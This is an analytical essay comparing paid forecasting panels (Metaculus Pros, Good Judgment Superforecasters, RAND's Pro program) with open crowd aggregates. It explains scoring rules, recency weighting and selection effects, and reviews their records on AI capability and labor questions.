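# Paid Pro Forecasters and Open Crowd Forecasts on AI Questions: Accuracy, Cost and Coverage

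## How Open Crowds and Paid Panels Produce a Forecast

Judgmental forecasting means estimating the numerical probability of a future event through research and judgment, usually without a formal statistical model, and then checking the estimate against what happened. The US intelligence community funded a large forecasting contest between 2011 and 2015, and several organizations have since offered forecasting as an ongoing service. They now regularly take questions about artificial intelligence, including questions about company filings, research milestones and how many jobs will disappear.

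Someone who wants such a probability can get it from an open crowd or a vetted panel. An open crowd is everyone who chooses to forecast on a public site, without being vetted or paid a fee. A vetted panel is a small group that an organization has selected for past accuracy and pays to forecast. Either way, the customer mostly sees an aggregate, which is one forecast computed from many people's forecasts.

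Metaculus, a forecasting site started by the physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin, has both an open crowd and a paid panel. It calls the crowd's combined forecast the Community Prediction and the panel's members Pro Forecasters, or Pros. Good Judgment Inc. also runs an open site, Good Judgment Open, and sells the forecasts of a panel whose members it certifies as Superforecasters. The research institute RAND had its own panel until recently.

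### The open route

One question on Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* is by what percentage the number of software developers employed in the United States will have changed by 2035, compared with 2025. Metaculus launched the Hub, a public page of forecasts, in 2026 with Renaissance Philanthropy and the Schultz Family Foundation. The question does not mention AI, but Metaculus attributes most of the changes that forecasters expect on the Hub to AI, partly because the government projects that total employment will grow by about 3% over the decade, and partly because of the reasons forecasters give. Anyone may forecast on the Hub's questions, and five Pros are paid to do so, which makes the Hub convenient for observing both an open crowd and a paid panel.

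A member of the public opens an account and enters a forecast. On a yes-or-no question, the forecast is a single probability. Here the answer is a number, so the forecaster uses sliders to draw a curve that spreads probability over the possible changes. Metaculus lets people revise their forecasts until the question closes and encourages them to do so. By default, it withdraws a forecast after 10% of the question's lifetime unless the forecaster updates or reaffirms it. On a question open for nine years, that is about eleven months. Forecasters don't stake money as they would on a prediction market, though some tournaments pay cash prizes to the most accurate.

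Metaculus then combines the latest forecast from each person, leaving out bots by default. For yes-or-no questions it takes the median, which is the middle value when the forecasts are put in order. The main reason to use a median is that it limits the effect of one extreme forecast. In an example from the site's FAQ, Alex says 80% and Bailey says 60%, so the median is 70%. When Cedar joins with 20%, the median drops to 60%. If Cedar had said 1% instead, the median would still be 60%, but the average would have been 47% rather than 53%.

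The example leaves out the weights. Metaculus numbers the standing forecasts from oldest to newest and gives forecast number n a weight proportional to e^√n. It counted a median of 27 active human forecasters per question on the Hub in early December 2026. With 27 forecasters, the newest forecast weighs about 66 times as much as the oldest, and the newest five together hold about 47% of the total weight. As a rule of thumb, when N people have forecast, roughly √N of them must change their minds to move the Community Prediction substantially. The aggregate can therefore react to news within hours if a handful of people are paying attention. On a question with few forecasters, a handful of people also largely determine the Community Prediction.

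For a numeric question such as the one on developers, Metaculus averages the forecasters' curves, again giving more weight to recent ones. The Hub shows the median of the combined curve. A separate statistics page shows how uncertain the crowd is and how much its members disagree.

Metaculus hides the Community Prediction from everyone for a while after a question opens, so that the first few forecasts do not anchor later ones. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* also explains that the aggregate is better than most of the forecasters in it, so a forecaster could earn decent scores just by copying it.

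The last step is resolution, when the outcome of the question is decided under criteria fixed in advance. Only Metaculus administrators can resolve a question. For the Hub's questions on occupations, they will use the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' annual employment figures. If the Bureau changes its job categories, they will map the new data back to the 2025 categories. When the facts stay unclear, or events overturn an assumption in the question, the administrators can rule the question ambiguous or annul it, and then nobody gets a score.

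### How the scores work

Metaculus picks its Pros largely by score, so the scores need explaining before the panel does.

The Brier score is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, averaged over questions. Lower is better. A forecast of 80% on an event that happens scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If the event does not happen, the same forecast scores 0.64. Someone who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25, which is a useful mark to keep in mind. (Some forecasting sites add up the squared gaps for "yes" and "no", which doubles every figure.)

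A Brier score alone does not show whether the questions were hard, so the peer score compares people on the same question. It takes the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, subtracts the average of the same logarithm for everybody else, and multiplies by 100. Higher is better. If the event in the FAQ's example happens, Alex (80%) scores +83.7, Bailey (60%) +40.5 and Cedar (20%) −124.2. Peer scores on a question always add up to zero.

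With only two forecasters or teams, the peer score becomes a head-to-head score. Suppose one predicts 90%, the other predicts 60%, and the event happens. The first leads by 100 × ln(0.9/0.6), or about 41 points. If the event doesn't happen, the first gave the true outcome 10% and the second gave it 40%, so the first trails by 100 × ln(0.4/0.1), or about 139 points. Logarithmic scores penalize misplaced confidence heavily, so one bad miss can outweigh several small wins. In this example, the bolder forecaster comes out ahead on average only if such events happen more than about 77% of the time.

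Both scores are "proper", meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting exactly what they believe. Over many questions, the scores also reward calibration, which means, for example, that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.

A peer score depends on who else is forecasting, so +20 against casual users and +20 against Pros are not equivalent. The Community Prediction has a positive peer score because an aggregate beats most of the individuals who feed it, which doesn't show how it would do against a good panel. Scores also depend on timing. Metaculus normally averages a score over the whole life of a question, which rewards people who forecast early and update often. A "spot" score counts only the forecast standing at one moment, usually when the Community Prediction appears, so it measures forecasters' judgment before they could copy the crowd.

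### Metaculus's Pros

An early Federation of American Scientists account, *(Mathematically) Predicting the Future with Professional Forecaster Philipp Schoenegger*, put the panel at about two dozen people. To join, a forecaster needed scores in the top 2% of all users, at least a year of experience and a history of explaining their forecasts in writing.

The current rules are more elaborate and no longer include the 2% cutoff. Metaculus now ranks candidates by a weighted average of three leaderboards: accuracy relative to peers, accuracy relative to a fixed chance baseline, and comment quality. Accuracy relative to peers counts most, but candidates must do well on all three. They also need at least 75 resolved questions across several subjects and a year of forecasting, and they must write clearly and be willing to disagree politely with their peers. Most Pros come from the Metaculus community,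 although the company also considers people with strong records elsewhere.

When Metaculus introduced these leaderboards, a reader asked whether someone could earn baseline points by copying the community forecast. Metaculus conceded that this would earn a high baseline score, but said that hiding the community forecast for certain periods partly addresses the problem. Requiring good written reasoning probably does more to keep copyists off the panel.

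Metaculus assembles a small team of Pros for each project. On the Labor Hub, the five Pros forecast the same questions as the public, and Metaculus requires them to share their reasoning. One Pro based the 2027 employment forecast on a mostly normal economy, then calculated the 2030 and 2035 figures as a weighted average of all the tournament's main employment questions. Another considered what would happen to employment if AI stopped getting much better, and expected "wide and shallow" effects that the labor market could absorb. These explanations let a client challenge the reasoning behind a forecast, which a median alone does not show.

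Schoenegger, one of the first Pros, told the Federation of American Scientists that he starts from very simple models and base rates, or how often similar things have happened before. The models make up at most half of his forecast, and the rest comes from background reading. For one tournament he entered all his numbers on the first day so that other people's forecasts would not sway him. He also said that sharing what you know in a public tournament helps your rivals, while explaining yourself is part of the job on a Pro project.

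A client who hires Pros first works out the questions with Metaculus, then receives probabilities and written reasoning on an agreed schedule. In a project on respiratory disease for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, Metaculus delivered monthly reports and published the Pros' insights in an open tournament. Several Pros have worked on AI. Peter Wildeford, for example, co-founded the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank.

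Besides their work on the Labor Hub, Pros provide the human baseline in FutureEval, Metaculus's benchmark of AI forecasters. In its early 2026 tournament, ten Pros forecast on 99 questions that bots also answered, covering many fields, including AI. Metaculus combined the Pros' forecasts almost exactly as it combines the crowd's, taking the median for yes-or-no questions and averaging the curves for numeric ones, but it gave recent forecasts no extra weight. A Pro forecast therefore differs from the Community Prediction mainly in who forecasts and how much work each forecaster puts into a question.

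### Superforecasters, and the quarrel over the name

Good Judgment's panel grew out of the Good Judgment Project, which won the 2011–2015 contest. Six teams in that contest put probabilities on hundreds of geopolitical events, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, a cofounder of Good Judgment, made the project's best forecasters famous in his book *Superforecasting*. The network now has nearly 200 members, according to Good Judgment's *Who are the Superforecasters?*

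New members come from Good Judgment Open, which has more than 100,000 users. Candidates must first forecast at least 100 questions there. According to selection rules that Bayesian quotes on a forecasting-market page, *Will I (@Bayesian) be a superforecaster before 2027?*, the company gives most weight to average accuracy per closed question, then to the quality of comments and to collegiality, since members work in teams. Those who consistently beat the crowd become eligible for a yearly selection, and successful candidates serve three months' probation. The page also includes a complaint that this process leaves much room for subjective judgment. It does, as does Metaculus's requirement that comments be clear and polite.

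If a client brought the developers question to Good Judgment, the company's question team would first help reframe it around the client's decision. Superforecasters would then discuss it on an internal platform, produce a first answer within days, and update it when new information justified a change. The company uses its own algorithm to combine their forecasts, refreshes the aggregate daily on a client dashboard, and can add periodic reports that summarize the reasoning. Because the algorithm is proprietary, outsiders cannot recompute the aggregate as they can the Community Prediction. The company's description of the service also doesn't give a minimum number of Superforecasters per question.

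Writers often use "superforecaster" for anyone with an excellent record. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* described Metaculus's Pros as "top professional superforecasters". Good Judgment's Warren Hatch objected in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, saying that he respects the Pros' work but that "Metaculus Pros are not Good Judgment Superforecasters". He says the word refers to a specific process in which a diverse group of trained people forecast as a team. The word is also a registered trademark of Good Judgment.

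The distinction is sound, even though the trademark gives Good Judgment a commercial interest in it. The two companies select forecasters from different sites by different rules and organize their work differently, so a measured result for one panel is only indirect evidence about the other. These differences don't show that either panel is better, and using one name for both would obscure the need to check.

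### RAND's Pros

The RAND Forecasting Initiative was a public crowd that included a paid group. It began as Foretell at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, became INFER at the University of Maryland, and then moved to RAND. Pineda (2021), in *Foretell's Pro Forecasters Gear Up for Season 02*, introduced the first 50 paid forecasters, most of whom had scored well on at least ten questions in the previous season. Metaculus and Good Judgment require a much longer record, and a good score on only ten questions could owe a lot to luck.

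By 2025, forecasters in RAND's *RFI Pro Forecaster Program* were expected to work 8 to 10 hours a month for a modest monthly payment. They had to forecast at least every two weeks, write rationales, and look out for questions getting little attention. This last duty meant that the program served to fill gaps in the crowd's coverage as much as to provide an elite panel.

The program no longer runs. In autumn 2025, Metaculus was still advertising a student tournament that offered places among the RAND Pros as a prize, but RAND has since shut down the platform and left a read-only archive. The archive records 3,433 forecasters and 409 published questions, of which 298 were scored.

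### The same people on both sides

All three panels recruited mainly from open crowds, including one another's. RAND's *Apply to be an RFI Pro Forecaster* invited people who had ranked in the top 50 on sites such as Metaculus or Good Judgment Open. Ryan Beck, for example, has been a Metaculus Pro, an INFER Pro and a member of Metaculus's staff.

On the Labor Hub, the Pros' forecasts also count toward the Community Prediction. Five Pros among 27 forecasters would be nearly a fifth of the crowd, and if they were the last five to update, recency weighting would give their forecasts almost half the total weight. The other forecasters can also read the Pros' reasoning and adjust their own forecasts. A paid Pro forecast that is close to the public number therefore doesn't amount to two independent opinions in agreement.

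## Why a Selected Group Can Beat a Crowd, and What Comparisons Show

A panel can beat a larger crowd if its forecasters' greater skill outweighs the crowd's advantage in numbers. Whether it does depends largely on how often the members of each group err in the same direction, because averaging doesn't remove an error that everyone shares. Most comparisons of panels with crowds use questions on many subjects, few of them about AI, so they are evidence about forecasting in general.

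### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

Suppose that each event has a best probability, given everything publicly known, and that each forecaster misses it by some amount. Part of the miss is a bias, b, that the whole group shares. The rest is an individual error, which averages zero over many questions and has variance s², so s is its typical size. Any two forecasters' individual errors have a correlation, r, because people who read the same news story tend to be too high or too low together on that question.

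Now average n forecasts. The bias comes through at full strength and adds b² to the expected squared error. The individual errors partly cancel. The variance of their average is 1/n² times the sum of n variances, each s², and n(n − 1) covariances, each rs². Because the individual errors average zero, there is no cross term with the bias, and the total simplifies to:

expected squared error = b² + s²(r + (1 − r)/n)

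Extra people shrink only the last term, (1 − r)/n. A crowd of millions would still have an error of b² + rs².

With some invented numbers, the trade-off looks like this:

| Group | Shared bias b | Individual error s | Correlation r | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Pros | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.0108 |
| 1 Pro | 0.05 | 0.15 | – | 0.0250 |
| 200 users | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.0228 |
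| Unlimited users | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.0225 |
| 10 Pros, more biased | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.0308 |

The ten Pros have about half the error of the 200 users, and recruiting more users would barely reduce the crowd's error. The Pros keep their advantage until their shared bias reaches about 0.12. At 0.15, their error is larger than the crowd's, even though each Pro is still less erratic than the typical user.

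These errors raise expected Brier scores. If an event has probability p, a forecast's expected score is p(1 − p), which no forecaster can avoid, plus the square of the forecast's error. The Pros' advantage in the first case is therefore about 0.012 in expected Brier score.

Real Pros are sometimes wrong together. Metaculus' *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI*, the public page for FutureEval, lists three examples. The Pros put 6% on China's youth unemployment rate exceeding 18% in August 2024, and it did. They put 78% on Elon Musk attending the 2025 Super Bowl, and he didn't. They put 0.7% on a Metaculus bot reaching the top 100 in a Metaculus tournament in early 2025, and one did. The bots had put 81% on that last event, so they led the Pros by about 475 head-to-head points on that question. Over a hundred questions, that miss would lower the Pros' average by nearly five points.

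These examples suggest how this happens, but not how often, because Metaculus chose them as the bots' biggest wins. On the Chinese question, one Pro wrote, "I agree with other forecasters that the median outcome is a decrease." Discussion can correct a mistake, but it can also spread one, and ten forecasts that share a mistake contain much less information than ten independent ones.

### How far ahead the panels have been

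The most direct comparison of Pros with the Community Prediction also comes from FutureEval, which uses both as baselines for AI. In June 2026, the top two entries on its leaderboard scored 36.00 and 22.38, and the best AI model scored 19.54. The top two had no text labels, but they are almost certainly the Pros and the Community Prediction, in that order. No other reading fits *AI Forecasting in 2026*, a review by Metaculus's Ben Wilson, which put the best model about 16 points behind the Pros and close to the Community Prediction. If so, the Pros led the Community Prediction by 13.6 points.

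Those points are on a "skill score", which Metaculus derives from head-to-head scores to rank forecasters who answered different questions. It sets the score of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to zero. In the simplest case, if the Pros beat GPT-4o by 36 points on the questions they shared with it, and the Community Prediction beat it by 22 on a different set, the Pros rank 14 points ahead of the Community Prediction even though the two had no questions in common.

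Metaculus describes the scale as roughly comparable to peer scores, so the lead has an approximate meaning in probability. Since e^0.136 is about 1.15, the Pros gave the actual outcome about 15% more probability than the crowd did, on a geometric average. That sounds modest, like 69% instead of 60%, but the average includes the questions on which the Pros did worse. Suppose the Pros say 80%, the crowd says 55%, and such events really do happen 80% of the time. The Pros gain 37 points when the event happens and lose 81 when it doesn't, which averages out to a lead of just under 14. They would need to be that much better informed on every question, or better by far more on a few. (On numeric questions the scores compare probability densities, so the translation is looser.)

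Metaculus doesn't say whether the Pros and the crowd faced the same task, so the 14-point gap may partly reflect differences in questions or timing. It calculates the human baselines from all questions that both humans and bots forecast, going back to its first AI model. The Pros answer only about 100 questions per tournament, while the Community Prediction exists only for questions that also appeared on the main site. In Wilson's *FutureEval Spring Results* (2026), the Pros had three days for each question, and Metaculus scored the forecasts standing at the close. A crowd forecast from a few days earlier would have missed some news. The Pros are probably ahead, but the 14-point gap is a loose estimate, and it comes from the company that sells their services.

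Superforecasters were more accurate than the public on ForecastBench. In the summer of 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 39 Superforecasters and 500 members of the public to forecast questions from a set of 200, and took each group's median forecast. The Superforecasters' Brier score was 0.096 and the public's was 0.121. The difference of 0.025 is about twice the Pros' advantage in the invented example. The Superforecasters led by more on questions about statistical series (0.118 against 0.153) than on questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites (0.074 against 0.089).

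Market questions already come with a free forecast, the market price, which is hard to improve on. *The Copier Line*, an analysis of ForecastBench's market questions, compared 527 forecasters, including AI systems, with the market price that the benchmark had shown them. Of these, 442 scored worse than the price, and none demonstrably beat it.

The 500 members of the public were also a weaker opponent than an open crowd. The institute recruited them for a survey, whereas people on a forecasting site have taken up forecasting as a hobby. In *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review for the consultancy Arb, technicalities and Yagudin (2022) were 99% confident that forecasters beat the public. They called this almost trivial, since forecasters already care more about current affairs. The Community Prediction, by contrast, has ranked in the top ten of Metaculus's own leaderboard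 over every two-year period since 2016, according to Wilson's spring analysis. Beating a survey sample doesn't show that a panel would beat the Community Prediction. The institute doesn't sell Superforecasters' services, although Tetlock has had a leading role both there and at Good Judgment.

### Choosing people by their scores

A panel differs from a crowd in selection, pay, teamwork, updating and aggregation all at once. A Metaculus employee tried to isolate the effect of selection using the site's historical data, and the results were unfavorable to small panels.

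For each yes-or-no question, the employee ranked users by a reputation score earned before the question opened, which reflected their performance relative to others and how much they had participated. The employee then calculated a hypothetical Community Prediction from only the 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 or 30 top-ranked forecasters on the question, using the usual recency-weighted median, and compared its Brier score with those of the full community and of everyone outside the top group. The sample had 1,033 questions with at least 50 forecasters, but only 175 with at least 200.

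The best forecasters never clearly beat the full community, and did worse on average on questions with at least 100 forecasters. A group of the best five did worse even than the remaining forecasters. Groups of 20 or more reliably beat the remaining forecasters, but only on questions with fewer than 200 forecasters. Above that number, the remaining forecasters always did better on average. Removing the 5 to 30 forecasters with the lowest reputations made the Community Prediction slightly worse. New users start with a slightly negative reputation, so this filter may have removed newcomers more than bad forecasters.

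The main objection is that the imaginary panel may have lost because its forecasts were old. A top user might enter a careful forecast in January and never update it, while the full community keeps adding new ones until December. One reader suggested that this could explain the entire result, and proposed comparing the groups only at moments when many people had recently updated. The employee agreed that it was probably a sizable part of the explanation, but had no way to measure it. Another reader pointed to work by Mannes in 2014 on 90 data sets, in which small groups chosen for their records did beat the whole crowd, though not by much.

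In the formula, staleness works like shared bias. Everyone who forecast before a piece of news missed it, so averaging their forecasts doesn't remove the error. A panel that meets once is therefore a poor match for a question that stays open for two years. The employee similarly said that ten very good forecasters might beat a crowd of 200 on the afternoon they meet and still lose over the life of the question.

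Metaculus's bot tournaments offer a similar test without this problem, because all the bots forecast within the same 90 minutes. Metaculus ranks the bots on one set of questions, then compares the top ten with the Pros on a different set. In Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, the ten best bots scored −0.26 head-to-head against the Pros, which is close to equal, while all 274 bots together scored −12.08. The pattern was the same in the spring tournament, where the best bot alone scored −4.51, teams of two to ten scored around −2, and larger teams did worse until the decline leveled off at about 50 bots.

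With staleness removed as a factor, choosing on past scores helped a great deal, and most of the benefit of averaging came from the first few members. It would be a mistake to assume the effect is the same size for people. Metaculus entered 65 bots in the spring to compare models, all with the same prompt and some running on weak models. Bots like these probably share many errors, and no human crowd includes dozens of members entered partly to measure how poorly they forecast.

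### Teams, pay and practice

The Good Judgment Project has the best-known results on selected people, but it also changed their working conditions. Each year it named the top 2% of its forecasters Superforecasters and put them together in elite teams. Tetlock reports in *Superforecasting* that the first group had an average Brier score of 0.25 in the year they earned the title, against 0.37 for everyone else. (The project used the doubled scale, so these correspond to about 0.125 and 0.185 on the 0-to-1 scale.) That gap overstates the difference in skill, since people picked for a good year probably had some luck too.

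Forecasters who did well by luck should do worse the following year. Instead, the Superforecasters became more accurate, by about 50% on average according to Tetlock. This is strong evidence that the selection found real skill, but much weaker evidence of how much of the improvement came from skill, because the new Superforecasters also had better teammates, a title to live up to and another year of practice. The project tested teamwork separately by randomly assigning ordinary forecasters to work alone or in teams, and the teams were 23% more accurate in the first year. Teaming therefore helps people with no special record, and an open site could in principle get some of that benefit too. Tetlock cofounded Good Judgment, so he has an interest in these results.

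The RAND Pros were in a similar position when their program was called INFER, which put them in one large team with sub-teams and assigned them questions. INFER's *How our 2023 Pro Forecasters earned their spot* (2023) described them as consistently more accurate than the crowd. In the 2022 season, three of the ten most accurate forecasters were Pros, including the top one. As a team, the Pros had a relative Brier score of −1.04, and a negative score means smaller errors than other forecasters made.

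This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The Pros' score was only the second best among teams, and seven of the top ten individuals were not Pros. INFER also did not compare the Brier score of the Pros' aggregate with that of the rest of the crowd, which a buyer would want to see. That comparison would have been awkward to make because the Pros largely were the crowd, submitting 21,225 forecasts that season and accounting for most of the site's activity. INFER ran the program and had reason to present it well.

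An earlier season on the same platform, then called Foretell, had the opposite result. Technicalities and Yagudin mention that a team including Yagudin finished with a relative Brier score four times better than that of the platform's official "top forecaster" team. Yagudin is not a neutral source, but the case shows that an organizer's selection can miss the best available people.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of pay. To do that, an experiment would have to pay a random half of a group of equally good forecasters and keep everything else the same. Based on INFER's numbers, pay seems to increase the number of forecasts, which is valuable when a question would otherwise attract three. The Metaculus employee expected payment and personal accountability to make people work harder than they do when forecasting casually, and gave this as a reason not to apply the reputation test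 directly to a paid panel.

### Combining the numbers

How an organization combines forecasts can matter as much as whose forecasts it collects. The clearest example is the study behind a common claim about the Good Judgment Project, that its Superforecasters beat US intelligence analysts by 30%. Technicalities and Yagudin traced the claim to Goldstein and colleagues, who compared the project's methods with a prediction market for analysts. The winning method used forecasts from ordinary forecasters as well as Superforecasters, and Good Judgment later confirmed that the study had no Superforecaster-only pool.

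The winning method took people's latest forecasts, weighted them by past accuracy, expertise and psychological profile, and then "extremized" the result, pushing it toward 0% or 100%. Each forecaster has only part of the evidence and hedges for the rest, so an average of their forecasts is too cautious. Squaring the odds, for example, turns 70% into about 84%. Combined this way, the project's forecasts beat the analysts' market. Their plain average did notably worse than the analysts, and a prediction market among the forecasters did about as well as the one among the analysts. Goldstein and colleagues picked the winning method after seeing the results, which slightly overstates its accuracy, though several of the project's other methods came within 2%.

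Recency weighting is a milder adjustment, but it makes the average noisier. With 27 forecasters, an average using Metaculus's weights is about as noisy as an equally weighted average of 15. When individual errors are correlated, this added noise is small compared with the benefit of fresher forecasts.

The Metaculus employee's test also included the Metaculus Prediction, an algorithm the site used at the time alongside the Community Prediction. It included every forecaster but gave more weight to those with better records, and it extremized the result. In most of the comparisons it beat both the full community's median and the small groups of top users. Past accuracy was therefore useful for weighting forecasts even where using it to choose a panel didn't help, and the site could weight forecasts this way without paying anyone to forecast.

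## The Record and the Disputes on AI Questions

There is much less evidence on AI questions than on forecasting questions in general, and it doesn't clearly favor panels. Nobody seems to have compared Metaculus's Pros with the Community Prediction on AI questions alone, so the evidence has to come from separate contests with different forecasters.

### The open crowd and the "near chance" charge

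In 2023, Metaculus reviewed all the resolved AI questions on its site. The review covered 64 yes-or-no questions, with 10,497 forecasts from 2,052 people, and 88 numeric questions. Their topics included AI capabilities, lab funding, legislation and export bans. On the yes-or-no questions, the Community Prediction had a Brier score of 0.207, against 0.25 for forecasting 50% every time. The Metaculus Prediction, the site's performance-weighted aggregate, scored 0.182.

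Metaculus was responding to a claim that its crowd was "near chance" on such questions. It said that a worse score of 0.237 came from a small subset of the questions, and that even an ideal forecaster scores poorly on hard questions. If an event has a 35% chance, someone who forecasts exactly 35% can expect a score of 0.35 × 0.65, or about 0.23. Metaculus also simulated the 64 questions assuming the crowd's probabilities were exactly right, and the crowd still scored worse than 0.207 in nearly a quarter of the runs.

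This is a good defense of the crowd's calibration, but a calibrated forecaster may not know much. Someone who says 50% about events that happen half the time is perfectly calibrated. A forecaster who was 71% confident on every question and right 71% of the time would score about 0.207, which is useful but not impressive. Always saying 50% is also an easy baseline to beat. If 30% of the questions had resolved "yes", saying 30% every time would have scored 0.21.

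The sample is also small. The crowd's lead over the 50% baseline was 0.043, and with 64 independent questions the standard error would be roughly 0.024. But AI questions aren't independent, since many depend on how fast AI improves. If the scores on any two questions had a correlation of just 0.05, the standard error would double and the lead could easily be luck. "Near chance" was probably too harsh, but the results on yes-or-no questions alone couldn't disprove it.

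The numeric questions are better evidence. Metaculus scored them by treating each forecast curve as a series of yes-or-no forecasts (will the answer be below 10, below 11, and so on) and averaging the Brier scores. The Community Prediction scored 0.096, while a flat curve that spread probability evenly over the possible answers scored 0.172. Metaculus estimated a less than 0.1% chance that the flat curve would score as well by luck.

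The weighted version lost its lead on these questions, scoring 0.103. Extremizing helps when forecasters hedge too much, but Metaculus explained that the crowd had been overconfident on the numeric AI questions where it did worst, and that extremizing increased that overconfidence.

Metaculus doesn't appear to have published a newer review of AI questions alone, although its track-record page lets readers filter for them. The 2023 scores are therefore weak evidence of how well the crowd has forecast the faster progress since then.

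A much larger study is only loosely relevant to AI. Blizovsky (2026), in the Hebrew article *Tel Aviv University Study*, describes a paper in PNAS that analyzed 1,014,122 forecasts from Metaculus and the prediction markets Polymarket, Kalshi and Manifold. The probabilities were close to the actual frequencies on average, and the preprint, *The knowability of the future*, adds that this was true even early on, when information was scarce. But the forecasts were systematically too high for technology events. That result is for technology as a whole, and on AI benchmarks forecasters have mostly made the opposite error of expecting too little.

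### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021, the Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt and his research group started a contest to predict the best AI scores on four benchmarks, or standard tests, each June from 2022 to 2025. They recruited forecasters through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accuracy, and offered $5,000 in prizes per question. The best AI at the time scored 6.9% on MATH, a set of competition math problems. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that the forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and that the actual score was 50.3%.

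That forecast was too low only because the 50.3% result came out on the day the question resolved. The previous record was about 7%, so a day earlier the forecast would have been too high. The forecasters were also far too low on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams, where they expected 57% and AI reached about 68%. They were somewhat low on a video benchmark and somewhat high on a test of how well image classifiers resist deliberate tampering.

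Hypermind's interface limited how wide a forecaster could draw the curve, which may have made the forecasts look more confident than they were. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast of the 2026 MATH score without this limit from Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with strong records and an interest in AI. Despite the good pay, they also underestimated progress, since the score reached in 2022 was already at about the 75th percentile of their forecast.

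In the second year, an open crowd answered the same questions. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) compared forecasts made in the summer of 2022 for MATH and MMLU in June 2023. His forecasts were close to the Community Prediction, and both results fell comfortably inside his range. He judged that Metaculus did slightly better than he did. Hypermind did well on MATH, but the MMLU result fell far outside its range, even though its forecasters had an extra month of information. One participant asked whether some of Hypermind's forecasts were a year old, a problem for any panel that doesn't update its forecasts.

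Steinhardt's overall ranking put Metaculus and himself first, then the AI experts and the Superforecasters from another tournament, and Hypermind last. The middle of that ranking is weakly supported. The tournament's questions were about 2024, which hadn't happened yet, so Steinhardt judged its forecasts against Metaculus's Community Prediction of August 2023. Judging forecasts against the crowd's own later forecast favors the crowd. Only the comparison with Hypermind used real outcomes, and there were two of them. Steinhardt's ranking is still the closest thing to a direct test of paid forecasters against an open crowd on AI, and the open crowd did better.

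Benchmark questions can also produce disputes over resolution. When a version of GPT-4 that could run code reached 84.3% on MATH, one reader found nothing in Metaculus's question text that excluded it. Another pointed to an early comment that ruled out calculators. Forecasters who had read only the question might have been predicting something different from those who had also read the comments.

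### Superforecasters and experts since 2022

The tournament in Steinhardt's ranking was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 with 80 Superforecasters and 89 experts. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI went on to do:

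| AI outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts and the Superforecasters both expected slower progress than occurred, and the Superforecasters were further off on all four questions. If these were yes-or-no questions, the experts would lead by about 104 head-to-head points per question, far more than the Pros' estimated lead over the Community Prediction in FutureEval. The results support Steinhardt's decision to rank the experts above the Superforecasters. The tournament had no open crowd. Metaculus had a public question on the Olympiad gold medal at the time, but the institute didn't include it in the comparison.

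The institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), runs monthly surveys of AI experts, the general public, and people with a history of accurate forecasts (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). One round included 277 experts, 58 accurate forecasters and 1,022 members of the public (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025). The public group is a survey sample, so LEAP doesn't test an open crowd either.

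In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked LEAP forecasts against events. The forecasters with strong records and the public underestimated AI the most, and the experts were closer but still too low. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of extremely hard math problems, Todd forecast a score of 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most panelists' forecasts. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Most panelists expected AI to handle three-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, and it did in April. The forecasters with strong records expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of the year, but it was $100 billion by July.

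Todd is a LEAP panelist who had argued publicly that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, so the result supports his own position. He also wrote in October, when many of the forecasts still had until December. A forecast that is too low can be proved wrong as soon as AI passes it, but one that is too high can't be proved wrong until the deadline, so early scoring finds more underestimates. This can't explain a miss as large as the one on FrontierMath, but it is a reason to wait before concluding that nearly every forecast was too low. Todd also notes that most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on GDP or employment so far.

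Metaculus's Pros made the same kind of error when they gave only a 0.7% chance that a bot would reach the top 100 of a Metaculus tournament, and one did. A forecast of 5% would have saved them about 197 points, and would have lost them about 4 if no bot had made it. The 5% forecast scores better on average whenever the true chance is above roughly 2%, so the Pros needed to be very sure that the chance was lower. That is hard with a technology that is improving quickly. This is one question, and it compared the Pros with bots rather than the open crowd, so it shows only that careful, paid forecasters can be badly overconfident about AI.

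### Does forecasting skill carry over?

The 2022 tournament suggests that these misses are specific to AI, and that Superforecasters' skill does transfer beyond the short-term political questions on which they proved themselves. Across all 38 resolved questions, Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than a sample of the educated public. The Superforecasters' skill held up on questions running two or three years, in fields from nuclear weapons to energy, but they fell behind on AI.

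A shared tendency to predict little change could explain that, and the tournament's climate questions are one way to check. The Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. The Superforecasters were also closer on the cost of green hydrogen, which fell less than either group expected. They predicted less change than the experts did in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate than the experts' on climate but less accurate on AI.

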